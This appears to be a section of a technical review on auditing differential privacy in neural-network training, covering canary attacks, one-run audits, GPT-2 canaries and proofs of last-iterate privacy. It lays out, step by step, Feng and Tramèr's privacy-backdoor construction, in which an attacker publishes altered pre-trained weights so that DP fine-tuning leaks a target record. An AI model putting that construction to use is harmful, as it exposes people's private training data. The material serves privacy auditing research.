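For each experiment, Cebere and colleagues audited 5,000 models and used the Gaussian method with 95% confidence limits. Their baseline attack flipped the label of a training record and scored each model by its loss on that record. With 250 insertions and a noise multiplier of 4, the accountant's bound on ε is about 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is a very weak guarantee.

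On both CIFAR-10 networks, the random-weight attack matched the accountant's bound at clipping norms of 1, 2 and 4. The label-flip attack fell short of the bound, in some settings by a wide margin. Choosing the weight by simulation did not improve the result further on these networks.

On the Housing data, the random-weight attack beat the label flip but was no longer tight. The attack that chose its weight by simulation came close to the bound, with little variation over five independent runs. Cebere and colleagues also tried a random direction across all the weights, as Andrew and colleagues did in their federated-learning audit. This attack beat the label flip but did worse than the single-weight attacks, perhaps because a random direction in 68 dimensions overlaps with the real gradients.

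Sampling error lowers the ε that even a tight audit can certify. With 2,500 models on each side, the best possible attacker would average about 60 false positives and 60 false negatives, and the confidence limits on those counts would lower the certified ε from 24 to about 22. The Gaussian method also extrapolates a long way to reach values this high, but its assumption is reasonable when the score is mostly a sum of Gaussian noise.

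The comparison with the label flip changes both the canary and the score, so it does not separate how much each weakness of planted examples contributed. It still shows that the low bounds from earlier attacks on the final model were not evidence that the final weights protect a worst-case gradient.

### Rarer insertions

The other two schedules also use 250 insertions, so the accountant's ε is the same, but they spread the insertions over more updates. The fourth column applies the √k rule from the previous section to the paper's noise level.

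| Canary enters every | Updates | Accountant's ε | Last-iterate ε by the √k rule | Outcome of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step | 250 | 24 | 24 | Matches the accountant |
| 5 steps | 1,250 | 24 | 8.6 | Below the accountant, well above the label flip |
| 25 steps | 6,250 | 24 | 3.3 | Lower again, still well above the label flip |

Cebere and colleagues attribute the decline to the noise that accumulates between insertions, which is consistent with the rule. They attribute part of the remaining gap to the attack's failure to influence the real gradients between insertions, and they test that explanation separately with a loss they designed. The attack uses a weight that the real gradients barely change, which makes the signal clear but also means that changing the weight has almost no influence on those gradients. The low bounds at 5 and 25 steps could therefore reflect extra privacy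 or a weak attack.

Even the sparsest schedule uses the canary far more often than ordinary training would. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128, a given image appears in a batch about once every 390 steps. Ordinary training would use a record at every step only if each batch were the whole dataset.

*Beyond Membership* independently tests the least-moved-weight attack with secret batches, adapting it to the case where one record replaces another. The adapted attack inserts +C for one record and −C for the other, and the auditor sees only the current model at each audited step. On a network trained from scratch on shopping records, the results closely followed the proven bound for replacement. The attack also gave the tightest bounds on an image model with only its last layer fine-tuned, but these bounds weakened as the sampling rate fell. Part of that decline may be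 statistical, because at low sampling rates the estimates were still rising after 2,500 training runs.

### Does a record used at every step gain anything?

Cebere and colleagues conclude from the every-step result that hiding the intermediate models does not amplify privacy for a record used at every step. For the networks where the audit was tight, this follows without having to show that the attack is the best possible. The true ε with the intermediate models hidden and the true ε with them released both lie between the audit's lower bound and the accountant's upper bound, so when the bounds meet, the two values must be equal, apart from sampling error.

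The result also rules out any general theorem that gives a smaller last-iterate ε at every step count, for every loss and every gradient of length C, because such a theorem would have to cover these runs. The calculation for records with constant gradients had already ruled it out. The audit shows that the worst case can also occur with ordinary images and standard networks.

This conclusion does not hold for every model, though. If the loss is curved, hiding the iterates can protect even a record that takes part in every step. Suppose the curvature makes each update shrink any existing displacement along the canary's direction by 1%. With a canary at every step and a noise multiplier of 4, the last-iterate μ after 250 steps is 3.25 instead of 3.95, and ε is about 18.5 instead of 24. After 2,500 steps, the all-iterates μ has grown to 12.5, while the last-iterate μ has levelled off at about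 3.5.

This effect was unlikely to appear in the CIFAR-10 audits, which were short, used a small learning rate, and pushed a weight that barely affects the loss. On the Housing data, the random-weight attack may have met some of this resistance. A better-chosen weight gave a nearly tight result, which shows that the resistance does little to strengthen the algorithm's guarantee. It might still help protect a real record whose gradient always lay in a resisted direction.

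### Unknown starting weights and fine-tuning

Cebere and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 audit with random initial weights that the auditor did not know, using standard Xavier initialisation. They saw no difference, and explain that such schemes add only a little variance. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a layer of 400 inputs and 120 outputs, where Xavier initialisation gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.06, three times the shift that 250 insertions produce at C = 1. An auditor who saw only the final value of such a weight would get a μ of about 0.3. The reported result would make sense if the initial weights varied between runs but the auditor still subtracted them. The experiment would then show only that the attack doesn't depend on one favourable starting point.

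This doesn't affect the main result, because the accountant's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the initial weights. It matters for an outsider who downloads a model trained from scratch and has no record of its initial weights.

Fine-tuning removes part of that obstacle, since the pre-trained weights are often public. Cebere and colleagues took AlexNet, an image classifier trained on public data, and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. The random-weight attack was again tight when they inserted the planted gradient at every step.

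### Could a real record produce these gradients?

Cebere and colleagues argue that a neural network's loss is irregular enough that some record could probably produce any given sequence of gradients. They treat finding that record as outside the scope of an audit. It seems doubtful that any record could produce the sequence they use in an ordinary network. The gradient for a weight between two units is the output of the first unit times the error signal at the second, so a record that moves one weight usually moves many others, in the same layer and in neighbouring ones. A record's gradient also tends to shrink as the model learns to classify the record, but the attack requires a full-length gradient in one weight for the whole run.

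Modi and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to reproduce a different gradient attack with real inputs. In that attack, two groups of inserted gradients cancel each other until a filter against unusual records removes one group. They used a single-layer network, where a record's gradient points along its own features, so the direction was easy to control. But they could not control the gradients' size throughout training, and the filter consistently removed only about 1% of the records they intended it to remove. Their attack needed hundreds of coordinated records, so its failure is weaker evidence about a single canary.

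A record can produce nearly the right gradients if the attacker designs the model to make it do so. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) considers an attacker who publishes a pre-trained model with altered weights. A developer downloads it, freezes most of the layers and fine-tunes the rest with DP-SGD. In the simplest version, the developer trains only the final classification layer.

1. The attacker sets the frozen layers so that one unit has a large output h for the target record and zero for every other record.
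2. The weight from this unit to class j has the gradient h(sⱼ − yⱼ), where sⱼ is the model's probability for class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.
3. Because h is large, the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. If that class is wrong, the clipped gradient is about C/√2 in the weight to the wrong class, −C/√2 in the weight to the correct class, and almost zero everywhere else.
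4. Every other record contributes nothing to these two weights. After training, the attacker adds up their changes with the appropriate signs and gets the canary's accumulated signal plus noise.

The attacker can get the same quantity without reading the weights by querying the model on the target before and after fine-tuning, then dividing the difference between the two sets of class scores by h.

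The attack depends on the model continuing to misclassify the target as the same class, because the gradient would fall on different weights if the predicted class changed. An attacker who controls the final layer can prevent this by making one weight much larger than the others. If the developer initialises that layer at random, Feng and Tramèr assume that a change in the predicted class is unlikely enough to ignore.

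They tested the construction on a small image network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with a noise multiplier of 1. Their estimated lower bound was 64% of the accountant's ε at ε = 1, and 72–73% at ε = 3, 5 and 8. A version that fine-tuned several layers and concentrated the gradient on a single bias also reached 72% at ε = 3. These figures come from calculating the attacker's error rates numerically, not from counting successes over many trained models. The calculation assumes that the whole gradient falls on the chosen weights, but Feng and Tramèr measured a share of at least 97%, which lowers the estimates slightly.

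At ε = 3, the target entered only about 27 of 2,700 updates. If the auditor knew the batches, seeing only the final model instead of all the intermediate ones would reduce μ by a factor of ten. The reduction is much smaller here because the batches are secret, so even an attacker who sees every update cannot reliably tell which ones contain the target.

Feng and Tramèr conclude that any tighter guarantee against an attacker who sees only the final model must make assumptions that exclude backdoored models. This is slightly stronger than their results support, because a proof without such assumptions could still lower ε by about 36% at ε = 1 and by about 28% at the larger values. A much larger reduction would need them.

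Modi and colleagues point out that a developer can often rule out gradient insertion by computing every gradient from the training records. This defends against someone adding vectors to the update, but it doesn't help a developer who starts from a backdoored model, because the developer's own unmodified code then computes the attacker's gradient from a genuine record.

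## How much can an auditor find by planting only training examples?

An auditor who cannot insert gradients can still add a record to the dataset before training and then examine the final model, usually by measuring its loss on that record. Anyone who contributes data and later gets access to the final model could do the same.

Bounds from audits of this kind range from almost zero to nearly the proven limit. Much of the variation depends on who chose the initial weights, the canaries and the rest of the training data.

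### Mislabelled, blank and low-variance canaries

The usual canary is an image with a wrong label. Its gradient is large at first because gradients grow with the model's error. But if the auditor labels a cat "truck", training on the real cats in the dataset moves the model back towards the right answer. With heavy noise, the model may never learn the wrong label, and if it does, the error shrinks and so does the gradient. Auditors therefore also plant images unlike anything else in the data, such as a blank image, which has few similar images to counteract its effect. ClipBKD, which Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea introduced in 2020, builds a canary along the direction in which the training data vary least, where other records have little effect.

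Modi and colleagues compared several canaries at a proven ε of 10. They trained 200 small convolutional networks with the canary and 200 without, using ordinary images, random batches and the same random initial weights each time. The table also gives results with their filter against unusual records. All the figures rely on statistical shortcuts that favour the auditor.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST | MNIST, filtered |
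|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Only the canary changes within each column. The CIFAR-10 result of 0.47 therefore reflects the use of mislabelled images as canaries, since planting a different image revealed far more through the same kind of final model.

After every pass through the data, the filter drops the five records in each class with the largest gradient entries, which removes 8–10% of the images by the end. Modi and colleagues prove that this leaves the accountant's bound unchanged. Each record's score depends only on that record and on the model, which is already private, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after filtering. They conclude that either the filtered algorithm leaks less or auditors need better tests. The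 filter probably does protect these canaries, because it removes them. But the guarantee has to cover every possible record, including one whose gradients are never large enough for the filter to remove it.

*Beyond Membership* tested both planted examples and inserted gradients. On the shopping-records network, where inserted gradients had followed the proven bound, planted examples gave weaker results. Planted examples also generally became less effective at later training steps, especially at low sampling rates. Both kinds of audit examined the current model at each step, so the secrecy of earlier models cannot explain the difference.

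### Initial weights that make the canary stand out

DP-SGD's privacy proof holds for any initial weights, so an auditor may choose the ones that make the attack easiest, as Annamalai and De Cristofaro did.

1. They split the training data in half and trained a network on one half without privacy. For CIFAR-10, they first trained it on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes.
2. They used the resulting weights as θ₀ in every private run. The other half of the data then produced small gradients, because the model already fitted that kind of image.
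3. They planted a blank image, whose gradient stood out against the small gradients of the ordinary images.
4. They ran DP-SGD 100 times with the blank image and 100 times without it, using the whole dataset as the batch at every step.
5. They scored each final model by its loss on the blank image and converted the error rates to ε with the Gaussian method.

Here the auditor chooses the initial weights and the canary, but the other records are ordinary images. Anyone who publishes a pre-trained model for others to fine-tune also controls the initial weights. The auditor's weights come from normal training, unlike those in Feng and Tramèr's backdoored models.

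The table compares this choice with reusing one set of random initial weights in every run. Each audit figure is an average over five repetitions. The last column is a rough estimate of what a perfect attack would certify with the same number of models and one threshold fixed in advance.

| Proven ε | MNIST, random weights | MNIST, chosen weights | CIFAR-10, random weights | CIFAR-10, chosen weights | Perfect attack, 200 models |
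|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 6.6 |

At ε = 10, a perfect attacker would have error rates of about 16%. With only 100 models on each side, the confidence limits raise these rates to about 24%, and the certified ε falls to between 6 and 7. The MNIST results with chosen weights are close to this ceiling, so most of the gap between 6.48 and 10 comes from the number of models, not from extra privacy. Annamalai and De Cristofaro picked each threshold using the same scores, which raises their figures somewhat. Their best single repetition on MNIST reached 8.28.

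They also tested why the chosen weights help by increasing the pre-training on MNIST from zero to five passes through the data. The average clipped gradient at the first private step fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and the audited ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

Every record takes part in every step of these runs. In the Gaussian model, that is the schedule under which hiding the intermediate models does not weaken the audit. The MNIST results suggest that this can also hold for a planted image scored by its loss. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether such audits can be tight with random batches and realistic data.

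### Dataset size, clipping norm and last-layer training

With the chosen weights and a proven ε of 10, smaller datasets gave higher bounds.

| Records | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.41 | 7.01 |
| 1,000 | 7.21 | 6.95 |
| 30,000 (MNIST) or 25,000 (CIFAR-10) | 6.48 | 4.96 |

Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute the decline to more noise, but this is hard to reconcile with their set-up. They scaled the learning rate with the size of the dataset, so each record's contribution to the weight updates stayed the same, as did the noise for a given number of steps. The combined gradient of all the other records does grow with the dataset, and it can vary between runs or cancel the canary's effect.

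Raising the clipping norm C adds noise without lengthening a gradient that is already shorter than C. If a canary's gradient has length 1, raising C from 1 to 10 divides its μ by ten. Annamalai and De Cristofaro found looser audits at C = 10 than at 0.1 or 1, and suggest that a tighter privacy analysis might be possible there. An auditor with every intermediate model would lose the same amount of signal, so this result is not evidence that hiding those models helps. The extra noise also lowered accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1, from 97.2% with C = 1 to 85.6% with C = 10.

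The highest bounds came from training only the last layer. Annamalai and De Cristofaro took a large image network pre-trained on a public dataset, trained its last layer on CIFAR-10, and planted a ClipBKD canary. With 1,000 models and a proven ε of 10, they report bounds of 9.33 for a pre-trained last layer and 9.19 for a randomly initialized one. The paper's introduction gives 8.30 and 7.69 for what appears to be the same comparison. In both versions, the starting weights matter much less than in full training.

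When only one layer is trained, the auditor can aim the canary's gradient in a direction where other records' gradients are small, without controlling the initial weights. The models were also useful, with accuracy above 91%. Of the audits in this section, this one comes closest to showing a near-complete leak to someone who controls only one training record, although training lasted just 25 steps, each on the full dataset.

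### Many canaries in one training run

Training hundreds of large networks is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that instead uses many canaries in a single run.

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set.
2. The developer trains one model.
3. The auditor scores every canary. With only the final model, the score is the negative of the loss.
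4. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The number of correct guesses gives the lower bound.

If training is (ε, 0)-differentially private, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even given the results of the other guesses. The number of correct guesses among r is therefore no larger, in distribution, than the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, then at 95% confidence that probability is at least about 84%, which gives ε ≥ 1.6. A positive δ adds a correction that grows with the number of canaries.

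Even a perfect attack can give a loose bound with this method. Steinke and colleagues calculate an example with 100,000 canaries, each hidden by independent Gaussian noise, in which the true ε is 4.38 and the best certified value is 2.68. The gap arises because their theorem must also hold for algorithms that occasionally reveal many records at once, so its bound is looser than the independent Gaussian noise in this example would allow.

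The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch. When the auditor could see every iterate and inserted 5,000 gradients as canaries, the bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 at proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A Gaussian calculation suggests that a perfect attack with the same number of canaries would certify about 1.9 at ε = 4 and 3.5 at ε = 8. The bounds are therefore low mostly because the audit used a single run.

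To audit the final model, Steinke and colleagues planted test images with correct or random wrong labels as canaries. Adding more canaries did not steadily improve these audits. The confidence limits are wide when there are few canaries, and the model lacks the capacity to memorise them all when there are many. Adding ordinary training images weakened the audits considerably, although it had made no difference to the gradient audits. They could not tell whether the final model really leaks less or the attack is weak.

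*UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) reports that the best earlier one-run result for a final model was about 1.3, with 1,000 canaries and a proven ε of 4. The drop from 1.8 to 1.3 cannot be attributed only to hiding the intermediate models, because the auditor also switched from inserted gradients to planted examples.

The bounds are lower still when the canaries are a small part of a normal dataset. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, 2025) used 1,000 canaries alongside 49,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images. At a proven ε of 8, Steinke's method gave a lower bound of 0.29 with ordinary canaries and 0.31 with mislabelled ones. A perfect attack on 1,000 canaries that did not affect one another would certify about 2.7, so the limits of auditing with a single run explain only part of the gap between these bounds and 8.

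### Better canaries and better scores

Canaries in the same run can interfere with one another. If two are similar, training on one lowers the loss on both, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that both were in the data. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating how much each image's presence changes its own score and the scores of others. The method selects images that strongly affect their own scores and weakly affect the rest, then adjusts their pixels to strengthen the first effect and weaken the second. It updates one model throughout instead of retraining it after each adjustment, so designing canaries takes up to a hundred times less computation than with earlier methods.

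Boglioni and colleagues use one of those more compute-intensive methods. They include a random half of the canaries, train a small network without differential privacy, and measure the gap in loss between the included and excluded halves. They then differentiate through the whole training run to calculate how a small change to each canary pixel would have affected this gap. This derivative is called a metagradient. They adjust the pixels to widen the gap, draw a new random half, and repeat the procedure 500 times. This takes about 100 hours on one GPU, but the images can be reused for other networks and noise levels.

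Boglioni and colleagues also used a newer one-run procedure by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2024). The auditor pairs the canaries, the training set includes one from each pair, and the auditor guesses which one was included. For each candidate ε, the auditor then tests whether that many correct guesses is plausible under a full trade-off function rather than a single pair of ε and δ. The table gives the results at a proven ε of 8. The last column is for images altered only to make their gradient in a separate network as long as possible, which one of the paper's reviewers suggested.

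| Training | Ordinary canaries | Mislabelled | Metagradient | Longest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| MNIST, from scratch | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| MNIST, fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.47 | 0.92 |

The auditor chose only the canaries. The initial weights were random or came from pre-training on public images, and the rest of the data was ordinary. For every type of canary on both datasets, fine-tuning gave higher bounds than training from scratch, which fits Annamalai and De Cristofaro's finding that a canary stands out more when the model already fits the other records. The success of the longest-gradient images on CIFAR-10 suggests that ordinary canaries did poorly in large part because their gradients were weak. At a proven ε of 1, optimised canaries lost most of their advantage.

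For the metagradient canaries and models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the newer procedure raised the bound from 0.39 to 0.73. Part of that gain may come from the guessing game, in which the auditor decides which of two canaries was present. Telling apart datasets that differ by replacing one record with another can be easier than detecting whether one record was added.

*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni et al., 2025) improves the score used to infer membership rather than the canaries. Some images are hard to classify whether or not the model trained on them, so a high loss does not always mean that an image was left out. The auditor therefore trains a second network, on images that the audited model never saw, to predict the score each canary would get if it had been left out. The auditor then infers membership from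 how far the actual score exceeds that prediction.

With 5,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images as canaries in a nearly full training set, this raised the average bound only from 0.21 to 0.25, taking the better of the two one-run procedures each time. The bound rose more, from 0.10 to 0.27, when all 20,000 training images were canaries. Liu and colleagues found that neither procedure was consistently better and that wrong labels didn't help. Differences this small call for caution, because in Boglioni and colleagues' MNIST experiments, Steinke's method gave a bound of about 0.2 for ordinary canaries at every proven ε from 1 to 8. That looks more like an effect of picking the best number of guesses than like leakage.

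### When the auditor designs the whole training set

Liu and Xiong let the auditor control the data and the network architecture, but keep the initial weights random. In their strongest audit, the whole training set consists of random vectors, each with a random label from 1,000 classes, so a model can only predict a label by memorising it.

The auditor trains on all the canaries, then compares the final model's loss on each vector's real label with its loss on a fresh random label. Both losses are for the same vector, so differences in difficulty between vectors largely cancel. With 2,000 canaries, one run of a two-layer network gave a lower bound on ε of 3.06, when the proven ε was 8. A version with 10,000 canaries gave 3.78.

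This comparison also tests exchanging one record for another, because the auditor guesses which of two labels a record had. If the proven ε is for adding or removing a record, as is usual for DP-SGD, the audited value could exceed it without any error in the code. One of Liu and Xiong's audited values is 1.089 for a proven ε of 1, although chance could also explain the excess.

The table sets this audit beside others that used only the final model.

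| Audit | Initial weights | Canaries | Other training data | Bound / proven ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, CIFAR-10 | Random | Blank image | Ordinary | 0.69 / 10 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, CIFAR-10 | Chosen by the auditor | Blank image | Ordinary | 4.96 / 10 |
| Modi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random | ClipBKD | Ordinary | 2.93 / 10 |
| Boglioni and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one run | Public pre-training | 1,000 metagradient images | Ordinary | 1.21 / 8 |
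| Liu and Xiong, one run | Random | 2,000 random vectors | None | 3.06 / 8 |

Only the two rows from Annamalai and De Cristofaro show the effect of a single choice. Differences between the other rows also reflect the network, the batches and the number of runs.

### A language-model audit

Liu and Xiong also audited GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using only the final model. They compared their canaries with a design by Panda and colleagues (2025), who add new tokens to the model's vocabulary and use them in the canary texts. No ordinary text contains these tokens, so other training examples have little effect on how well the model learns them. Liu and Xiong reproduced Panda and colleagues' best lower bound on ε, about 1.3 when the proven ε was 4.

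In their own version, each canary is one new token repeated several times, followed by another new token repeated several times. The model has to memorise which token follows which. This design gave higher bounds than Panda and colleagues' design at every number of canaries tested. GPT-2 started from its public pre-trained weights and trained only on canaries the auditor chose.

Liu and Xiong then mixed such canaries with ordinary text. When the dataset was fairly large, the canaries barely affected the model's performance on normal language, so a developer could audit a useful model during its only training run. The bound first rose with the number of canaries, as the statistics improved, and then fell as more canaries shared the same new tokens. A person's real text would contain no such tokens, and every other text that uses the same words would also affect the model's predictions for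 them.

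## When can hiding the intermediate models be proved to improve privacy?

A low audit bound could mean either that the final weights leak little or that the attack is weak. A proof can tell these apart if it shows that the true last-iterate ε is below the accountant's figure. Such proofs exist for losses whose gradient steps never push two models further apart, as in logistic regression. For neural networks, the known upper limits either do not apply or are far too high to be useful.

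### How later noise covers an earlier record

Most of these proofs use an argument from *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018). In this argument, two training runs start with the same weights, and their data differ only in the record used at step 1. After that step, the two models are at most s apart. From then on, both runs apply the same updates and add fresh noise. If ν is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient (σC/b in DP-SGD notation, with batches of b records), a step with learning rate η adds noise of standard deviation ην to each weight.

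Suppose that no update can increase the distance between two models. After T noisy steps, Feldman and colleagues prove that

D_α ≤ α s² / (2T η²ν²)

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions P and Q apart:

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( E_Q[(P/Q)^α] ) / (α − 1)

If D_α is at most ρ for all neighbouring datasets, the algorithm is (ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differentially private. Two Gaussians with standard deviation ην and means a apart have D_α = αa²/(2η²ν²). The final models are therefore no easier to tell apart, by this measure, than two such Gaussians with means s/√T apart. (The paper's informal statement omits the square on the distance, but the full theorem has it.)

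The Gaussian model gave the same 1/√T for a canary that enters once, at the first step, but that calculation required the other gradients to be constant. Here they may depend on the weights in any way that does not widen the gap, and constant gradients are the worst case.

Just before the first noise is added, the models are a small distance apart but perfectly distinguishable, and the proof must show that they are hard to distinguish at the end. Feldman and colleagues connect distance to distinguishability with a shifted divergence, D_α^(z)(P‖Q), which is the smallest value of D_α(P′‖Q) over all distributions P′ that one can make from P by moving each outcome at most a distance z. In effect, z is the part of the distance between the models that noise has not yet covered. The proof tracks z with three rules.

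1. If both runs apply the same update and it cannot widen gaps, z stays the same. If their updates differ by up to s at that step, z rises by s.
2. Each addition of noise allows the proof to reduce z by any amount a, at a cost of αa²/(2η²ν²).
3. By the last step z must be zero, and the sum of the costs is the limit on D_α.

Because the Rényi divergence grows with the square of a, covering a gap in many small, equal parts gives the smallest total. Covering s in T equal parts gives a total of T × α(s/T)²/(2η²ν²), which is the formula above.

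In a single pass over n records, one record per step, the limit on the first record's privacy loss is 1/n of the limit on the last record's. Hiding the intermediate models does not protect the last record any further, so it does not improve the differential privacy guarantee for the whole run, which must cover every record. Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing the training on public records, which need no protection, or stopping at a random step, which lowers the limit for every record to the order of (ln n)/n. Neither method needs random or secret batches, so these guarantees also hold against an auditor who knows the schedule.

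The same rules apply to a record that is used more than once. Suppose it is used at the first of every k steps. Then k additions of noise cover each displacement, so the total divergence is k times smaller than under composition, and the corresponding μ is √k times smaller. The √k rule is therefore a proven limit for this schedule when the loss meets the condition on updates. The argument doesn't improve the bound for a record used at every step, because a new displacement arrives with every addition of noise. If a record's last use falls on the final step, the privacy loss from that use isn't reduced either.

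### Where convexity and smoothness come in

With a single weight θ and loss f, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small gap between two models by about 1 − ηf″(θ). If the loss is convex, f″ is never negative, so the factor is at most 1. If the loss is also M-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, then f″ ≤ M, and a learning rate of at most 2/M keeps the factor at or above −1. Under these conditions, the gap cannot grow, and the same holds for any number of weights.

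If the loss isn't convex, the factor exceeds 1 wherever the loss curves downwards. A step can also move two nearby models much further apart if the loss isn't smooth. For example, with the loss |θ| and a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves models at 0.001 and −0.001 to −0.099 and 0.099.

Logistic regression meets both conditions. If every feature vector has length at most 1, each record's gradient also has length at most 1 and M is 1/4, so the learning rate can be anything up to 8.

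### A limit that stops growing

For a record used again and again, the argument so far gives a limit that still rises with the number of steps. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed this growth by keeping the weights in a bounded convex set. After each update, the algorithm projects the weights onto the set, which means moving them to its nearest point. Their theorem uses these quantities:

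- n is the number of records, and T the number of steps, each on a random batch of b records.
- Every record's loss is convex and M-smooth, with a gradient of length at most L.
- The learning rate η is at most 2/M, and ν is the noise defined above.
- D is the diameter of the set, the largest distance between two points in it.

Up to constant factors, the two limits are

composition: D_α ≲ (αL²/(n²ν²)) × T

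last iterate: D_α ≲ (αL²/(n²ν²)) × min{T, Dn/(Lη)}

For random batches, the theorem also requires a minimum amount of noise and an upper limit on α.

The last-iterate limit stops growing after a burn-in of about Dn/(Lη) steps. One record moves the weights by up to ηL/b when it is in the batch, which happens in a fraction b/n of steps, so on average it moves them by up to ηL/n per step, regardless of batch size. The burn-in is the number of steps this drift would take to move a model across the set, a distance of D.

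To prove the limit, Altschuler and Talwar ignore everything before the last R steps, because the two models are at most D apart when those steps begin, whatever happened earlier. They then split the noise of each remaining step into two parts. One part hides what the record contributes during those steps, which adds privacy loss proportional to R. The other hides the gap D, which adds loss proportional to D²/R. The total loss is lowest when R is about Dn/(Lη), and this minimum does not depend on T.

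Altschuler and Talwar also show that no proof can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their example, every loss is zero except that of one record, which is linear. The weight moves at random within an interval, and including that record makes it drift towards one end. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, though. The lower bound's constant is 10⁻⁷, which they did not try to improve. The theorem also assumes a constant learning rate. If the learning rate decays, its final value determines the burn-in, and the limit keeps rising, though more slowly than under composition.

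For a numerical comparison the constants matter. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, give both limits as Gaussian privacy for full-batch training. When the burn-in is a whole number of steps, they are

composition: μ = L√T / (nν)

last iterate: μ = √(4LD/(ηn)) / ν, for T ≥ Dn/(Lη)

For logistic regression on 50,000 records with features of length at most 1, L = 1. If D = 10, η = 2 and ν = 0.02, composition gives μ = √T/1,000, while the last-iterate limit is μ = 1 from step 250,000 onwards.

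| Steps | μ by composition | ε by composition | μ, last iterate | ε, last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 4,000,000 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.2 | 18 | 1 | 4.4 |

The ε values are for δ = 10⁻⁵. Both limits are valid in every row, so a developer may use the lower one. Composition gives the lower limit up to a million steps, which is four times the burn-in. Each step here is a full pass through the data. With random batches of 500 and the same noise, the limits cross at about the same number of steps according to Altschuler and Talwar's explicit formula, but that is only 10,000 passes.

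A smaller set would make the crossing happen earlier, but it also restricts the model. With D = 10, the weights can have length 5 and the predicted probabilities can reach 99.3%, while with D = 1, every prediction would lie between 38% and 62%. Raising the learning rate to its maximum of 8 helps more, moving the crossing to 250,000 steps.

### Strongly convex losses

A loss is m-strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least m in every direction. Developers usually get this property by adding a penalty of (m/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. Each update then multiplies any gap by at most

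c = max{|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηM|}

which is below 1 for learning rates under 2/M. Old displacements fade by themselves, so the weights do not have to stay in a bounded set.

Altschuler and Talwar credit Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021) with the first proof that the last-iterate limit levels off for such losses when every batch is the whole dataset. Ye and Shokri extended the result to smaller batches in 2022, and Ryffel, Bach and Pointcheval did so independently. Altschuler and Talwar reach the same result by their own method, with a burn-in of about 1/(ηm) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

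Bok and colleagues found the exact value for full-batch training:

μ = (L/(nν)) × √[ (1 − c^T)/(1 + c^T) × (1 + c)/(1 − c) ]

For learning rates up to 2/(M + m), no smaller μ is valid for all such losses, because some quadratic losses reach this μ. As the number of steps grows, μ approaches the value that composition gives for (1 + c)/(1 − c) steps, which is 199 steps for c = 0.99 and 1,999 for c = 0.999. The earlier figures for a canary whose displacement shrinks by 1% a step came from the same formula, and the theorem shows that no loss in this class with the same c can leak more.

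Their proof introduces a third, imaginary training run. It starts at some intermediate step with the same weights as one of the two real runs, gradually mixes in the updates of the other, and ends with the other's final weights. The proof counts privacy loss only over the steps in which the imaginary run moves from one real run to the other, whereas composition counts it over every step since the start. The proof uses the full trade-off function instead of the Rényi divergence, so converting to ε loses nothing.

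Bok and colleagues applied their result to regularised logistic regression on MNIST, with batches in a fixed, repeating order. The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Limit on ε | 50 passes through the data | 100 passes | 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bok and colleagues | 4.34 | 5.60 | 7.58 |
| Earlier Rényi limit | 5.82 | 7.61 | 9.88 |
| Composition | 30.51 | 49.88 | 83.83 |

Here, hiding the intermediate models gives a large, proven gain at a realistic length of training. Strong convexity contributes little of it. If c is so close to 1 that fading is negligible, the formula for a fixed batch order reduces to

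μ = (L/(bν)) × √(1 + (E − 1)/k)

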